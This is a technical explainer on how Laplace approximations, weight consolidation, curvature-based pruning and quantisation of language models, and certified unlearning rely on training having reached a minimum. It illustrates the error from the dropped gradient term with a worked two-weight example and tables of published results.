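The prior strength τ matters because it sets the width in any direction that the data don't constrain. One way to choose it is to maximise the model evidence, the probability of the training data averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. Integrating the bell curve gives

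log evidence ≈ −N·L(wₛ) − ½τ‖wₛ‖² − ½ log det(I + NH/τ)

The first two terms measure the fit and the penalty. The last term lowers the evidence when the data narrow the prior a lot, which disfavors needlessly flexible models. Developers can compute all three terms from the training data, so they don't have to set any aside for validation.

The derivation again drops the gradient, which would add ½GᵀA⁻¹G. On the stopped run, this term is 10,000 times the remaining loss of 0.0041, or about 41, so the formula understates the evidence by a factor of e⁴¹, or roughly 10¹⁸.

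An error this large is less serious when comparing architectures. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, report log evidence per training example. On that scale the error is only 0.0041, and architectures often differ by more. When they compared about 40 networks on each of several data sets, those with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy.

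They also tuned the prior during training, when the weights are not at a minimum, and acknowledged that this breaks the Laplace approximation's assumption. An alternative formula that doesn't assume a minimum gave poor results and took more computation.

The error matters more when choosing the prior, because a wrong centre can make the error bars too wide. Suppose the loss along b had its minimum at 0.2 and the run stopped after 1,000 steps at 0.924. The evidence formula, evaluated at 0.924, is highest at τ = 1.2, because a weight that large suggests a wide prior. The exact evidence is highest at τ = 33. A third weight with the same prior and no data bearing on it would then have a standard deviation of 0.93 instead of 0.17.

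Training to the end would not fully solve the problem. At b = 0.2 the formula gives τ = 21, and a prior of that strength moves the minimum of E below 0.2. One then has to retrain the weights under the new prior and recompute the prior for the new weights. David MacKay, who introduced the method to neural networks in 1992, alternated between these two steps, but retraining a modern network each time takes too much computation.

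### Finding the minimum of the linearised model

Antorán and colleagues propose alternating on the linearised model instead:

1. Linearise the network at the weights where training stopped, and calculate the Gauss-Newton matrix there.
2. Minimise the loss of the linearised model, including the penalty from the prior.
3. Choose the prior that maximises the evidence at that minimum.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until neither changes.
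5. Use this prior for the error bars, and keep the network's original answers.

The second step is much easier than training a network. The linearised model's outputs are linear in the weights and the loss is convex in the outputs, so the loss is also convex in the weights. Adding the prior gives it exactly one minimum. This holds even for networks with normalisation layers, whose own penalised loss has no minimum. In the example with the minimum at 0.2, the procedure settles at τ = 33 and b = 0.15.

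In their experiments, the methods being compared gave identical answers and differed only in their error bars. A lower loss on test data therefore means better error bars. Most of the networks had at most 46,000 weights, small enough to calculate the full Gauss-Newton matrix. For ResNet-50, with 23 million, they used a layer-by-layer approximation. "Plain" means the evidence formula at the trained weights:

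| Network | One prior: plain | One prior: repaired | Prior per layer: plain | Prior per layer: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.025 |
| ResNet | 0.252 | 0.017 | 0.236 | 0.016 |
| Pre-ResNet | 0.220 | 0.017 | 0.239 | 0.016 |
| ResNet with FixUp | 0.153 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.018 |
| U-Net | −1.164 | −1.793 | −1.703 | −2.240 |
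| ResNet-50 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.567 | 0.109 |
| ResNet-50 with FixUp | 0.412 | 0.128 | 0.360 | 0.096 |

The first five networks classified handwritten digits, and ResNet-50 classified small photographs. The U-Net reconstructed images from scans, a task in which the loss can be negative. FixUp replaces normalisation layers.

The repair cut the loss several-fold in the image classifiers. In the U-Net, the plain formula drove the prior strength of most blocks of layers to zero, leaving the uncertainty of their weights unlimited. But in the transformer, the repair only halved the loss with one prior and made no difference with a prior for each layer. The same was true of two smaller transformers. The transformer is the architecture closest to a language model, so the large gains on image networks may not carry over to language models.

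Other tests by Antorán and colleagues show that the error comes from the weights used in the evidence formula. The error bars hardly changed when they calculated the curvature at the linearised model's minimum instead of at the trained weights, but changed a great deal when they put different weights into the formula. That fits the two-weight example, where the location was wrong even though the curvature was right.

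They also tested whether longer training would make the repair unnecessary, but the plain and repaired error bars moved further apart as training went on, even without normalisation layers. Early stopping therefore can't be the only cause of the gap. Another may be the need to find new weights for each new prior, which longer training doesn't remove.

The repair can itself fail to converge. The figures above come from a simplified version of the linear model. For the ResNet, the full version should be equivalent, but it gave a loss of 0.083 instead of 0.017, and 0.149 when the optimiser started from the network's weights. With a fixed prior, a convex loss leads to the same minimum from any start. Training for 100 epochs was probably not enough to reach it, and Antorán and colleagues also suspect unstable optimisation.

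### Error bars that depend on an arbitrary scale

Normalisation layers cause a second problem. Doubling a group of scale-invariant weights leaves every answer unchanged but can change the error bars.

Suppose an output has a response of 1 to one such weight, the data contribute a total curvature of 3, and the prior strength is 1. The variance is 1²/(3 + 1) = 0.25. After the weight is doubled, it has to move twice as far for the same effect, so the response falls to ½ and the curvature to ¾. The variance becomes 0.25/(0.75 + 1), or about 0.14. The weight's final scale depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which should not affect how certain an answer is.

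The variance would be 0.25 again if the prior strength fell to ¼. Antorán and colleagues therefore give each scale-invariant group its own prior and set its strength using the evidence. They prove that the error bars then no longer depend on the scale, provided the evidence is computed at the linearised model's minimum. A single prior shared with other weights can't adjust in this way. In the table, separate priors improved the repaired results substantially for the U-Net and only slightly for most of the classifiers.

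Antorán Cabiscol later extended the approach to a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The language model studies described below don't appear to use it.

### Laplace approximations for fine-tuned language models

A large language model has too many weights to fit a bell curve over all of them, but a LoRA adapter is small enough. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on six sets of common-sense questions, then fitted a Laplace approximation to the adapter's roughly six million weights. They ignored interactions between layers and made predictions with the linearised model. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, adds only 1% to 5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning.

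They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the smallest data set, a version of the Winogrande test, ordinary fine-tuning for 5,000 steps left a gap of 31 percentage points. Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 2 points, with almost the same accuracy. In that experiment the evidence set the prior. In another, they used held-out validation data to set it and compared the method with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's outputs by one number to soften its confidence:

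| Calibration error, in percentage points | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| Winogrande, medium | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Yang and colleagues applied the method every 1,000 steps and treated each checkpoint as a minimum. The method usually helped throughout training, so it can clearly be useful away from a minimum. But they didn't measure the gradient, correct for it or compare the results with a fully converged run, so they did not test the effect of non-convergence.

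Better calibration is also weak evidence that the bell curve is accurate, because temperature scaling achieved most of the same improvement without using curvature. Fine-tuned models are so overconfident that almost any added uncertainty helps, and error bars that were too wide could even look like an advantage. Choosing the prior on validation data is safer because it doesn't use the evidence formula.

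Calibration is harder on unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues tested the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with questions from university-level subjects. Laplace-LoRA reduced the calibration error from 34 to 16 points in computer science and from 35 to 25 in law. The model was less overconfident, but a user who relied on its stated confidence in legal answers would still often be misled.

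Newer work makes the same assumption in other settings, and none of it appears to isolate the effect of non-convergence:

- *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, describes Laplace-LoRA as adding a prior to an ordinary fine-tuning checkpoint. If that run had no matching weight penalty, even its exact minimum would not be a minimum of E.
- *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) substitutes the pretrained weights for the minimum and calls this a common approximation. It presents the result as a "pragmatic, local" estimate around one trained solution.
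- *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) skips fine-tuning and measures the curvature at a fixed checkpoint.
- *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) found only a modest improvement in calibration. It treated every weight as independent, a shortcut that Yang and colleagues had also found unreliable.

### Reward models

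*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies Laplace-LoRA to a trained reward model and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and another scores 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The second has the higher raw score, but if the penalty is one standard deviation, the first ranks higher, at 1.8 to 1.5. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), this approach reduces over-optimisation when a system generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

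The penalty requires wider error bars on unfamiliar answers than on familiar ones, but the bell curve doesn't have to be centred correctly. Unfamiliar answers are likely to depend on directions that the training data left unconstrained, where the prior sets the width of the error bars. An evidence formula applied at unconverged weights can therefore make the penalty wrong for the unfamiliar answers it is meant for.

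A penalty can also fail far from the data. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) examined networks that predict a number using ReLU, a common activation function. Far from the training data, both the prediction and its standard deviation change linearly with distance. If the predicted score rises faster than the penalty, a search for high scores will keep moving away from the data. Language models may avoid the extreme version of this problem because normalisation limits the size of their internal activations.

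The assumption of a minimum is easiest to satisfy when only the last layer's weights are treated as uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes a method that fits a single linear layer, with a prior on its weights, to a language model's representation of each answer. This problem is convex for the usual loss on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so an ordinary optimiser can reach the minimum. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also uses a last-layer approximation, to choose which pairs of answers to show to human raters. It applies the approximation to an already trained reward model, so the last layer is at a minimum only if that training reached one. Neither paper tests what happens when training doesn't reach a minimum.

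### Keeping only part of the network

Treating some weights as uncertain and the rest as known makes the calculation feasible but makes the model look too certain. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that every such method gives a variance no larger than that of the full Laplace approximation, and that the gap never grows as more weights are treated as uncertain.

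Raha and colleagues also propose choosing the weights that most affect the network's outputs. This matched the full approximation more closely than earlier rules did, both on a network with 98,801 weights that predicts the release years of songs and on an image classifier with 1.7 million weights. One earlier rule keeps the weights with the lowest curvature because they are the most uncertain. Raha and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is the worst possible choice.

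The theory assumes that future inputs resemble the training data, and for unfamiliar inputs the ranking can reverse. In the two-weight example, the rule would keep a and drop b. For an unusual input whose output is a + b, the full approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all of it from b, but keeping only a gives 0.001. Developers who want to flag unfamiliar inputs can include some in the data used to choose the weights.

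In each run, Raha and colleagues gave every method the same trained weights and measured accuracy against the full Laplace approximation. An error in the centre would affect all the methods equally, so it would not show up in their comparison.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The same bell curve can also protect a model against forgetting. Training on a new task often overwrites what a model learned from an old one, and the developer may no longer have the old data. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, turns the posterior from the old task into a penalty during the new one:

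new loss + ½ Σᵢ hᵢ(wᵢ − wₛ,ᵢ)²

Here wₛ,ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, and hᵢ is its curvature, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Weights that matter to the old task become hard to change, while the others stay free to change.

The penalty is the Taylor expansion of the old loss without the gradient term. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020), which derives the penalty for systems that switch between operating modes, says that the old gradient is "obviously" zero at the optimum. The gradient is not zero if training stopped before reaching the optimum.

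In the two-weight example, the error does little harm. Let the old task be the run that stopped at (0, 0.905), and let the new one be the earlier fine-tuning task, with its minimum at (0.1, 2):

| Training on | Final (a, b) | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new task alone | (0.1, 2) | 0.520 | 0 |
| The new task with the penalty | (0.05, 1.45) | 0.136 | 0.126 |
| Both tasks together | (0.05, 1) | 0.130 | 0.130 |

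The penalty holds b near 0.905 instead of near 0, so b ends up too high. But the old loss barely depends on b, and the total loss is within 1% of the best possible. The centre of the penalty needs to be right mainly in steep directions, where training converges first. Saving the old gradient as well, which takes one more number per weight, would remove the remaining error in this example.

The method is much less safe if a later stage of training has moved the steep weights. Suppose a developer receives the fine-tuned model at (0.1, 0.916) and calculates the penalty there, using pretraining text, to protect the model's pretrained abilities. The pretraining loss is lowest at a = 0, but the penalty is centred on a = 0.1. If a third task with the same curvature pulls a towards 0.2, the weight settles at 0.15 and the pretraining loss rises to about 1.13. If the penalty had been centred on 0,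 the loss would have been 0.5. Developers should therefore record the weights and curvatures at the end of each stage.

*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) updates the bell curve after every task and centres it on the newly trained weights. The paper says the result is technically "not a valid Laplace approximation", because from the second task on, training minimises an approximation to the true posterior. The penalty for all later tasks omits any gradient left over at the end of a task.

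## Pruning and quantisation by curvature

Developers often compress language models to save memory. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values a weight can take from about 65,000 to 16. Many compression methods use curvature to predict how much each change will damage the model.

These predictions matter for safety because the model people run is often a compressed copy of the one the developer tested. Researchers can also calculate the same scores on examples of one behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, to find the weights that the behaviour depends on.

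### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced Optimal Brain Damage in 1989. It scores each weight by how much the loss should rise if a developer sets that weight to zero:

1. Removing weight q changes it by −w_q and leaves all the others alone.
2. The Taylor expansion predicts a change in loss of −g_q w_q + ½H_qq w_q², where g_q is the slope and H_qq the curvature along that weight.
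3. At a minimum, g_q = 0. **The derivation drops the gradient at this line.**
4. The score is ½H_qq w_q², and the developer removes the weights with the lowest scores.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Babak Hassibi and colleagues published a few years later, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. It minimises ½δᵀHδ, again without the gradient term, subject to δ_q = −w_q. The solution is

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × column q of H⁻¹

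and the predicted rise in loss is w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

Suppose two weights have nearly the same effect on the model's output. Each has a curvature of 1 and a value of 1 at the minimum, and the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is 0.9. Removing one adds 0.5 to the loss if the other stays at 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the other to 1.9, which reduces the increase to 0.095.

Scores for single weights can still be misleading when a developer removes many at once. Removing both of these weights adds 1.9 to the loss, ten times the sum of their scores. *Thanos* (Ilin and Richtarik, 2025) therefore solves for the removal of several weights together. With 30% of its weights removed this way in a regular pattern, Llama 3 70B averaged 52% accuracy on seven tasks, compared with 47% under an earlier method and 71% uncompressed.

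### What the missing term does to the score

The Hessian of the two-weight example has no off-diagonal entries, so both methods give the same scores. The table applies them to the run that stopped at (0, 0.905) and to the same model after 100 steps of fine-tuning, at (0.1, 0.916):

| Model | Loss | Weight removed | Score | Dropped gradient term | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped run | Training | b | +0.0041 | −0.0082 | −0.0041 |
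| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuning | b | +0.0042 | +0.0099 | +0.0141 |
| Fine-tuned | Pretraining | a | +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

On the stopped run, the score predicts that removing b will raise the loss by 0.0041. The loss actually falls by 0.0041, because training was moving b towards zero. After fine-tuning, b has moved only part of the way to its new target of 2, and removing it raises the loss by more than three times the predicted amount.

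Scoring the fine-tuned model on its pretraining loss gives the largest error. A researcher looking for the weights behind one behaviour faces a similar problem. Training rarely minimises the loss on that behaviour alone, so that loss can have a slope even if training ran to the end. A high score then shows that the behaviour is sensitive to a weight, but removing the weight could strengthen the behaviour. The researcher can easily check this by setting the weights to zero and running the model, whereas checking an influence function requires retraining.

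Keeping the gradient in the Optimal Brain Surgeon derivation changes the predicted rise in loss to

(w_q + s_q)² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g

where s = −H⁻¹g is the Newton step. The formula scores each weight at the value it would have at the predicted minimum, then subtracts the loss that finishing the training would remove. The subtracted part is the same for every weight, so it does not affect the ranking. For b on the stopped run, the Newton step leads to zero, and the formula gives 0 − 0.0041, which is correct.

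### Preserving the output of one layer

Most compression methods for language models avoid the model's own loss. They work on one layer at a time and try to preserve its output. If W is the layer's weight matrix and the columns of X are its inputs on some calibration text, they look for a compressed matrix Ŵ that minimises

‖(Ŵ − W)X‖²

The gradient of this objective is 2(Ŵ − W)XXᵀ, which is zero at Ŵ = W. Its curvature matrix for each row of weights is 2XXᵀ, so the curvature is never negative in any direction. The original weights are therefore always at a minimum of the layer's objective, even if the model's loss still has a slope and negative curvature there. For influence functions, the PBRF also puts the trained weights at a minimum of its objective by using the model's own predictions as targets.

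This objective also makes the calculation feasible, because every row of W shares the same curvature matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, that matrix has about 17 million entries.

Three widely used methods build on it:

- **Wanda** ignores interactions between weights, like Optimal Brain Damage. It multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest results.
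- **SparseGPT** prunes from left to right and adjusts the weights further right to compensate, using the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula.
- **GPTQ** does the same for quantisation. It rounds a weight to the nearest permitted value and puts the rounding error in the formula in place of w_q.

In the two-weight example, the outputs are 10a and 0.1b. Removing b in the stopped run changes the second output by 0.0905, and half the square of that is 0.0041. This equals the Optimal Brain Damage score, so the score measures the change in output exactly and is wrong only as a prediction of the loss.

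### Whether layer error tracks the model's loss

The layer-wise methods no longer need training to have converged, but they do need a small change in a layer's output to mean a small change in the model's loss. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *G²PTQ*, tested this while quantising Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to 3 bits. They added one change at a time to GPTQ and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They also measured the KL divergence from the uncompressed model's predictions:

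| Method | Perplexity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 11.28 | 0 |
| GPTQ, layer by layer | 55.60 | 1.50 |
| Preserving the output of whole transformer blocks | 18.73 | 0.51 |
| Also remeasuring the curvature as compression proceeds | 17.27 | 0.45 |
| Also correcting for the gradient | 17.48 | 0.36 |
| Also matching the model's final predictions | 16.12 | 0.33 |

A transformer block contains several layers, so its output reflects how their errors combine. Switching the objective from layers to blocks removed 83% of the excess perplexity. Correcting for the gradient raised perplexity slightly, although it brought the predictions closer to the original model's. In this test, using a layer-level objective did far more harm than ignoring the gradient.

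Layer error can be a better guide in other models. When Liu and colleagues quantised Llama 3 8B to 3 bits, GPTQ raised perplexity only from 4.09 to 4.99, and their full method raised it to 4.75.

Some new methods still use the model's own loss, for which dropping the gradient term requires the model to have converged. In *SVD-Surgeon*, Safari and Hutter (2026) split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, drop some of them, and use the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to adjust the strength of the rest. They justify using the formula by assuming that the weights have "converged near a minimum". To estimate the curvature, they compute the gradient on each calibration example. Averaging those gradients would have given them the missing term with almost no extra computation.

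Even without the gradient term, the adjustment reduced perplexity from 53 to 24 in a version of OPT-6.7B with 60% of its parameters removed. The uncompressed model's perplexity was 11. Safari and Hutter also damp the curvature and scale the adjustment, which may limit the harm from the missing gradient. They don't test a version that keeps the gradient, so we can't tell from this result whether the gradient term was small.

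### Unfinished training and displacement

A partly compressed model can have a nonzero gradient because training stopped before it reached a minimum or because compression moved the weights.

If rounding moves a from 0 to 0.05 in the stopped two-weight run, the slope along a rises from 0 to 5. The slope along b stays at 0.00905, all of it from unfinished training. Rounding disturbs steep and flat directions alike, but slope is displacement times curvature, so rounding creates large slopes mainly in steep directions, while unfinished training leaves small slopes in flat ones.

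A correction chosen to restore the original outputs would move a back to 0 and leave b unchanged, whereas one chosen to lower the training loss would also move b towards 0, which amounts to training the model further.

Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction for language models. The gradient at the original weights is zero if the objective measures the difference from the original model, but often nonzero if the objective is the ordinary loss on text, partly because the calibration text differs from the pretraining data. An auditor can separate the two sources by measuring the uncompressed model's gradient on the same text.

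### Early attempts to restore the gradient

In 2020, Singh and Alistarh extended WoodFisher, their version of Optimal Brain Surgeon for larger networks, to include the gradient. *Beyond Size* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2023) later included the gradient in a pruning score for language models, but dropped the terms that contain its square and ignored interactions between weights. The score has a curvature term and a gradient term, −g_q w_q, as in the second line of the Optimal Brain Damage derivation.

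The final score adds a term to the Wanda score: the size of the weight multiplied by the combined size of its gradients on 128 calibration examples. Because this term sums the sizes of the gradients, positive and negative slopes don't cancel out as they do in the derivation, which uses the average gradient.

Das and colleagues compared these choices while removing half the weights of Llama 2 7B:

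| Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.47 |
| Size of the weight alone | 16.03 |
| Weight times summed gradient | 119.72 |
| Weight times combined size of gradients | 7.09 |
| SparseGPT | 7.00 |
| Wanda | 6.92 |
| Wanda plus the gradient sizes | 6.86 |

The combined size of the gradients is a measure of curvature, because the average of the squared gradients is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian. Ranking weights by their size times the square root of that average gives the same order as Optimal Brain Damage with this substitute. The small gain over Wanda is therefore evidence for using the curvature of the model's own loss, but provides little evidence about the gradient term that Optimal Brain Damage drops.

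The summed gradient, which the derivation drops, did very badly. But that test does not rule out the full formula, because it used the gradient without any curvature term and ignored its sign. Ignoring the sign made a weight whose removal would lower the loss look as important as one whose removal would raise it.

### Correcting GPTQ as it goes

*First-Order Error Matters* (Zheng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) presents FOEM, a method that accounts for the gradient created when quantisation moves weights away from their trained values. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights after each rounding step, so those in later columns may have moved a long way before they are rounded. FOEM assumes that the original weights are at a local minimum and that the gradient is proportional to the distance from them. It therefore doesn't need to calculate gradients, but it doesn't account for any slope left by unfinished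 training.

The gains were largest where GPTQ had failed. At 3 bits, FOEM cut the perplexity of Llama 3 8B by 89.6% compared with GPTQ. It also raised the score of Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 51.7% to 74.9%, close to the uncompressed model's 78.6%. On Llama 2 7B, where GPTQ already worked well, perplexity at 3 bits fell only from 6.38 to 6.33.

The explanation for these gains is less convincing. GPTQ's adjustment moves the weights it has yet to round to their best values for the layer-wise objective, so no slope remains along them. In the earlier example of two similar weights, removing one creates a slope of −0.9 along the other, and raising the other by 0.9 cancels it exactly. FOEM may instead help because its formula pulls the remaining weights slightly back towards their original values, which could keep them from fitting the calibration text too closely.

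### The gradient left after compensation

In *Align, Then Correct* (October 2026), Song, Lee and colleagues measured the gradient that remains on the model's own loss. They quantised Qwen3-4B to 2 bits and added a small adapter beside each compressed matrix, like a LoRA adapter but calculated from a formula instead of trained. The formula gives the adapter that best restores the layer's original output, weighted by curvature.

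They then used an approximate curvature matrix to calculate the Newton step for the remaining gradient. This step was larger than the compensation in every layer, and more than ten times as large in most. They measured both in units that account for curvature, so a larger Newton step means a larger predicted fall in the loss.

To avoid overfitting, they shrank the compensation to a tenth of what the formula gave. At full strength, much of the tenfold gap would disappear. They also estimated the gradient from only 8,192 tokens, so some of that estimate must be noise.

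The gradient was still useful. Song and colleagues used it to update the adapters and compared the results with LQ-LoRA, the best earlier method in the test. They calibrated everything on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so C4, a collection of web pages, is the fairer test:

| Perplexity | Qwen3-4B: WikiText-2 | Qwen3-4B: C4 | Qwen3-8B: WikiText-2 | Qwen3-8B: C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
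| Uncompressed | 13.64 | 19.84 | 9.73 | 15.24 |
| 2 bits, no adapter | 21.11 | 29.21 | 12.43 | 19.19 |
| LQ-LoRA | 16.75 | 23.34 | 11.62 | 17.95 |
| Adapter with gradient step | 13.22 | 21.36 | 10.26 | 17.17 |

For Qwen3-4B, the compensation alone reached only 19.82 on WikiText-2, so most of the improvement came from the gradient step. Accuracy improved much less. On seven common-sense tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 60.1% with the gradient step and 59.7% with LQ-LoRA, compared with 66.7% for the uncompressed model.

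At higher precision, the compressed model had lower perplexity than the original. Qwen3-8B reached 14.15 on C4 at 4 bits, compared with 15.24 before compression. Undoing the damage from rounding could at best have restored 15.24, so some of the useful gradient must have existed before compression. Pretraining may have stopped early, but the training that followed could also have moved Qwen3-8B away from the best weights for predicting ordinary text.

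The gradient step therefore repairs damage from compression but also does some further training on Wikipedia text. Song and colleagues describe it as a mild adaptation. They did not test safety, and further training can change behaviour that perplexity does not capture. An auditor should treat a model compressed this way as a fine-tuned model and repeat the safety tests on it.

### Why the correction needs a limit

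The calculated step is much too long to use in full. Song and colleagues limited it to a fraction of the size of the compensation and tried several fractions on Qwen3-4B:

| Size of step, relative to the compensation | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.82 |
| 0.2 | 13.22 |
| 0.3 | 13.24 |
| 0.5 | 15.51 |
| 1 | 83.38 |

In most layers the calculated step was more than ten times the size of the compensation, so the best setting used less than 2% of the step. Using less than a tenth of the step in those layers left the model far worse than having no adapter. The quadratic approximation gave a useful direction, but it was accurate only over a small part of the distance to its own minimum. The large steps that Song and colleagues measured are therefore good evidence that the gradient is not zero, but a correction can gain less than their size suggests.

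Liu and colleagues had the same problem using a different objective. They try to restore each block's original outputs, so their gradient comes only from displacement. They compute that gradient exactly, after earlier blocks have changed the inputs. Qwen3-0.6B at 3 bits had a perplexity of 16.12 when they limited the correction and about 10¹² when they didn't.

They trace the problem partly to a mismatch of scale. The gradient comes from the block's actual error, but they estimate the curvature from a separate loss with random targets. Halving that second loss would quarter the estimated curvature and make the step four times as long, even though the model had not changed. GPTQ's own adjustment does not have this weakness, because it stays the same when the whole curvature matrix is multiplied by a constant.

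The method limits the predicted loss reduction from the gradient correction to a chosen multiple of the predicted loss change from rounding, shrinking the correction if necessary. Suppose the full correction would lower the loss by a predicted 0.5, but the limit is 0.1. The method then takes only 11% of the step, because the loss falls fastest at the start of the step.

The right multiple depends on how far the quadratic approximation holds, which cannot be determined from the approximation itself. Liu and colleagues therefore quantise each block with increasingly large multiples and stop when the block's measured error on 64 calibration samples starts to rise.

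## Certificates that data has been unlearned

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people ask a company to delete their personal data. A developer may also want to remove harmful or mislabelled examples from a training set. Deleting the files does not change a model already trained on them, and training a new model for every request is too expensive. Machine unlearning alters the existing model to try to get nearly the same result as retraining without the deleted data. An unlearning certificate is a proven limit on how distinguishable the altered model is from a retrained one.

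### What a certificate compares

Training and unlearning both involve chance, so a certificate compares two probability distributions over the final weights. A method gives (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every set S of possible weights,

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001. An outcome with a 10% chance after retraining then has at most a 27% chance after unlearning, so someone who inspects the weights learns little about whether the data was ever there. If both numbers are zero, the two distributions are identical.

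*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) adapted this definition from differential privacy, a property of training methods whose results barely depend on any single example. A model trained with differential privacy already has a certificate for one deletion, but the noise this training adds usually lowers accuracy.

Weights close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model that starts at zero, in which only one training example affects a certain weight. Any nonzero value of that weight, however small, reveals that the example was present. Certified methods therefore add random noise to hide the remaining difference.

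The definition has two versions. Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the retrained model itself. Much later work first puts the retrained model through the same unlearning procedure, with nothing to delete, so both models receive the noise. Neither version measures how well the model performs. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, point out that training and unlearning would satisfy the definition if both returned random weights drawn from the same normal distribution.

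### One Newton step and enough noise

Guo and colleagues' method is for linear classifiers with a convex loss and a weight penalty, which together have exactly one minimum. It works as follows, with the loss written as a sum over N examples:

1. During training, add a random linear term bᵀw to the loss.
2. To delete an example, change the weights by H⁻¹v. Here v is the gradient of that example's loss, including its share of the penalty, and H is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining examples.
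3. Calculate an upper bound r on the length of the gradient that is left on the remaining examples.
4. Choose the spread of b in the first step so that it hides a gradient of length r.

A model with a leftover gradient u exactly minimizes a slightly different loss, in which the random term is b − u instead of b. If the noise makes b and b − u almost equally likely, an observer cannot tell an imperfectly unlearned model from a perfectly retrained one. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 4.9r in each weight, where r is an upper bound on the length of u.

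The bound in the third step is 4γC²/(ρ²(N − 1)), where C limits the slope of any example's loss, γ limits how fast curvature changes, and ρ is the strength of the penalty per example. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, the bound is 1/(ρ²(N − 1)). With 100,000 examples, that is 0.1 if ρ is 0.01 but 10 if ρ is 0.001. Guo and colleagues also derive a much tighter bound that a developer can calculate from the data. Under either bound, the worst case grows with every deletion, so the developer must eventually retrain.

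In least-squares regression the loss is quadratic, so r is zero and the method needs no noise.

### Where the exact minimum comes in

Let g be the gradient of the full training loss at the trained weights. The gradient on the remaining examples is then g − v, and the update H⁻¹v adds v to it, plus a small error because the curvature changes along the way. What is left is g plus that error. At a minimum g is zero, and the bound r covers the rest. **If training stopped early, g remains in full, and r does not include it.**

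*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* notes that the result extends to approximate minima with a small extra error term. This works in practice for a linear classifier with a penalty, because the developer can train until the gradient falls below some tolerance and add that tolerance to r.

The noise can still raise the loss substantially. The stopped two-weight run has a gradient of 0.00905 along the flat weight b. Hiding this gradient at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires noise of 0.044 in the slope, and a change of that size moves the minimum along b by 4.4. On average, the noise adds 0.098 to the loss, about 24 times the 0.0041 that the unfinished training had left.

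*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) reports a leftover gradient of this kind. Because the loss was quadratic, the step would have left no gradient if it had started from an exact minimum. But without the random term, the measured gradient was not zero, even after long training runs. Starting short of the minimum would explain this.

### Two updates that agree only at a minimum

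Papers on certified unlearning write the Newton step in two ways. The retained-data update uses the gradient on the examples that stay, and the deleted-data update uses only the gradient of the examples that go:

retained-data update = −H⁻¹(g − v)

deleted-data update = H⁻¹v

Guo and colleagues compute the unlearning update from the gradient on the deleted data, which gives the same formula as influence functions. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) describes the same method with the gradient on the retained data. The two updates differ by −H⁻¹g, the Newton step that would finish the original training. This step is zero at a minimum, so authors often treat the updates as interchangeable.

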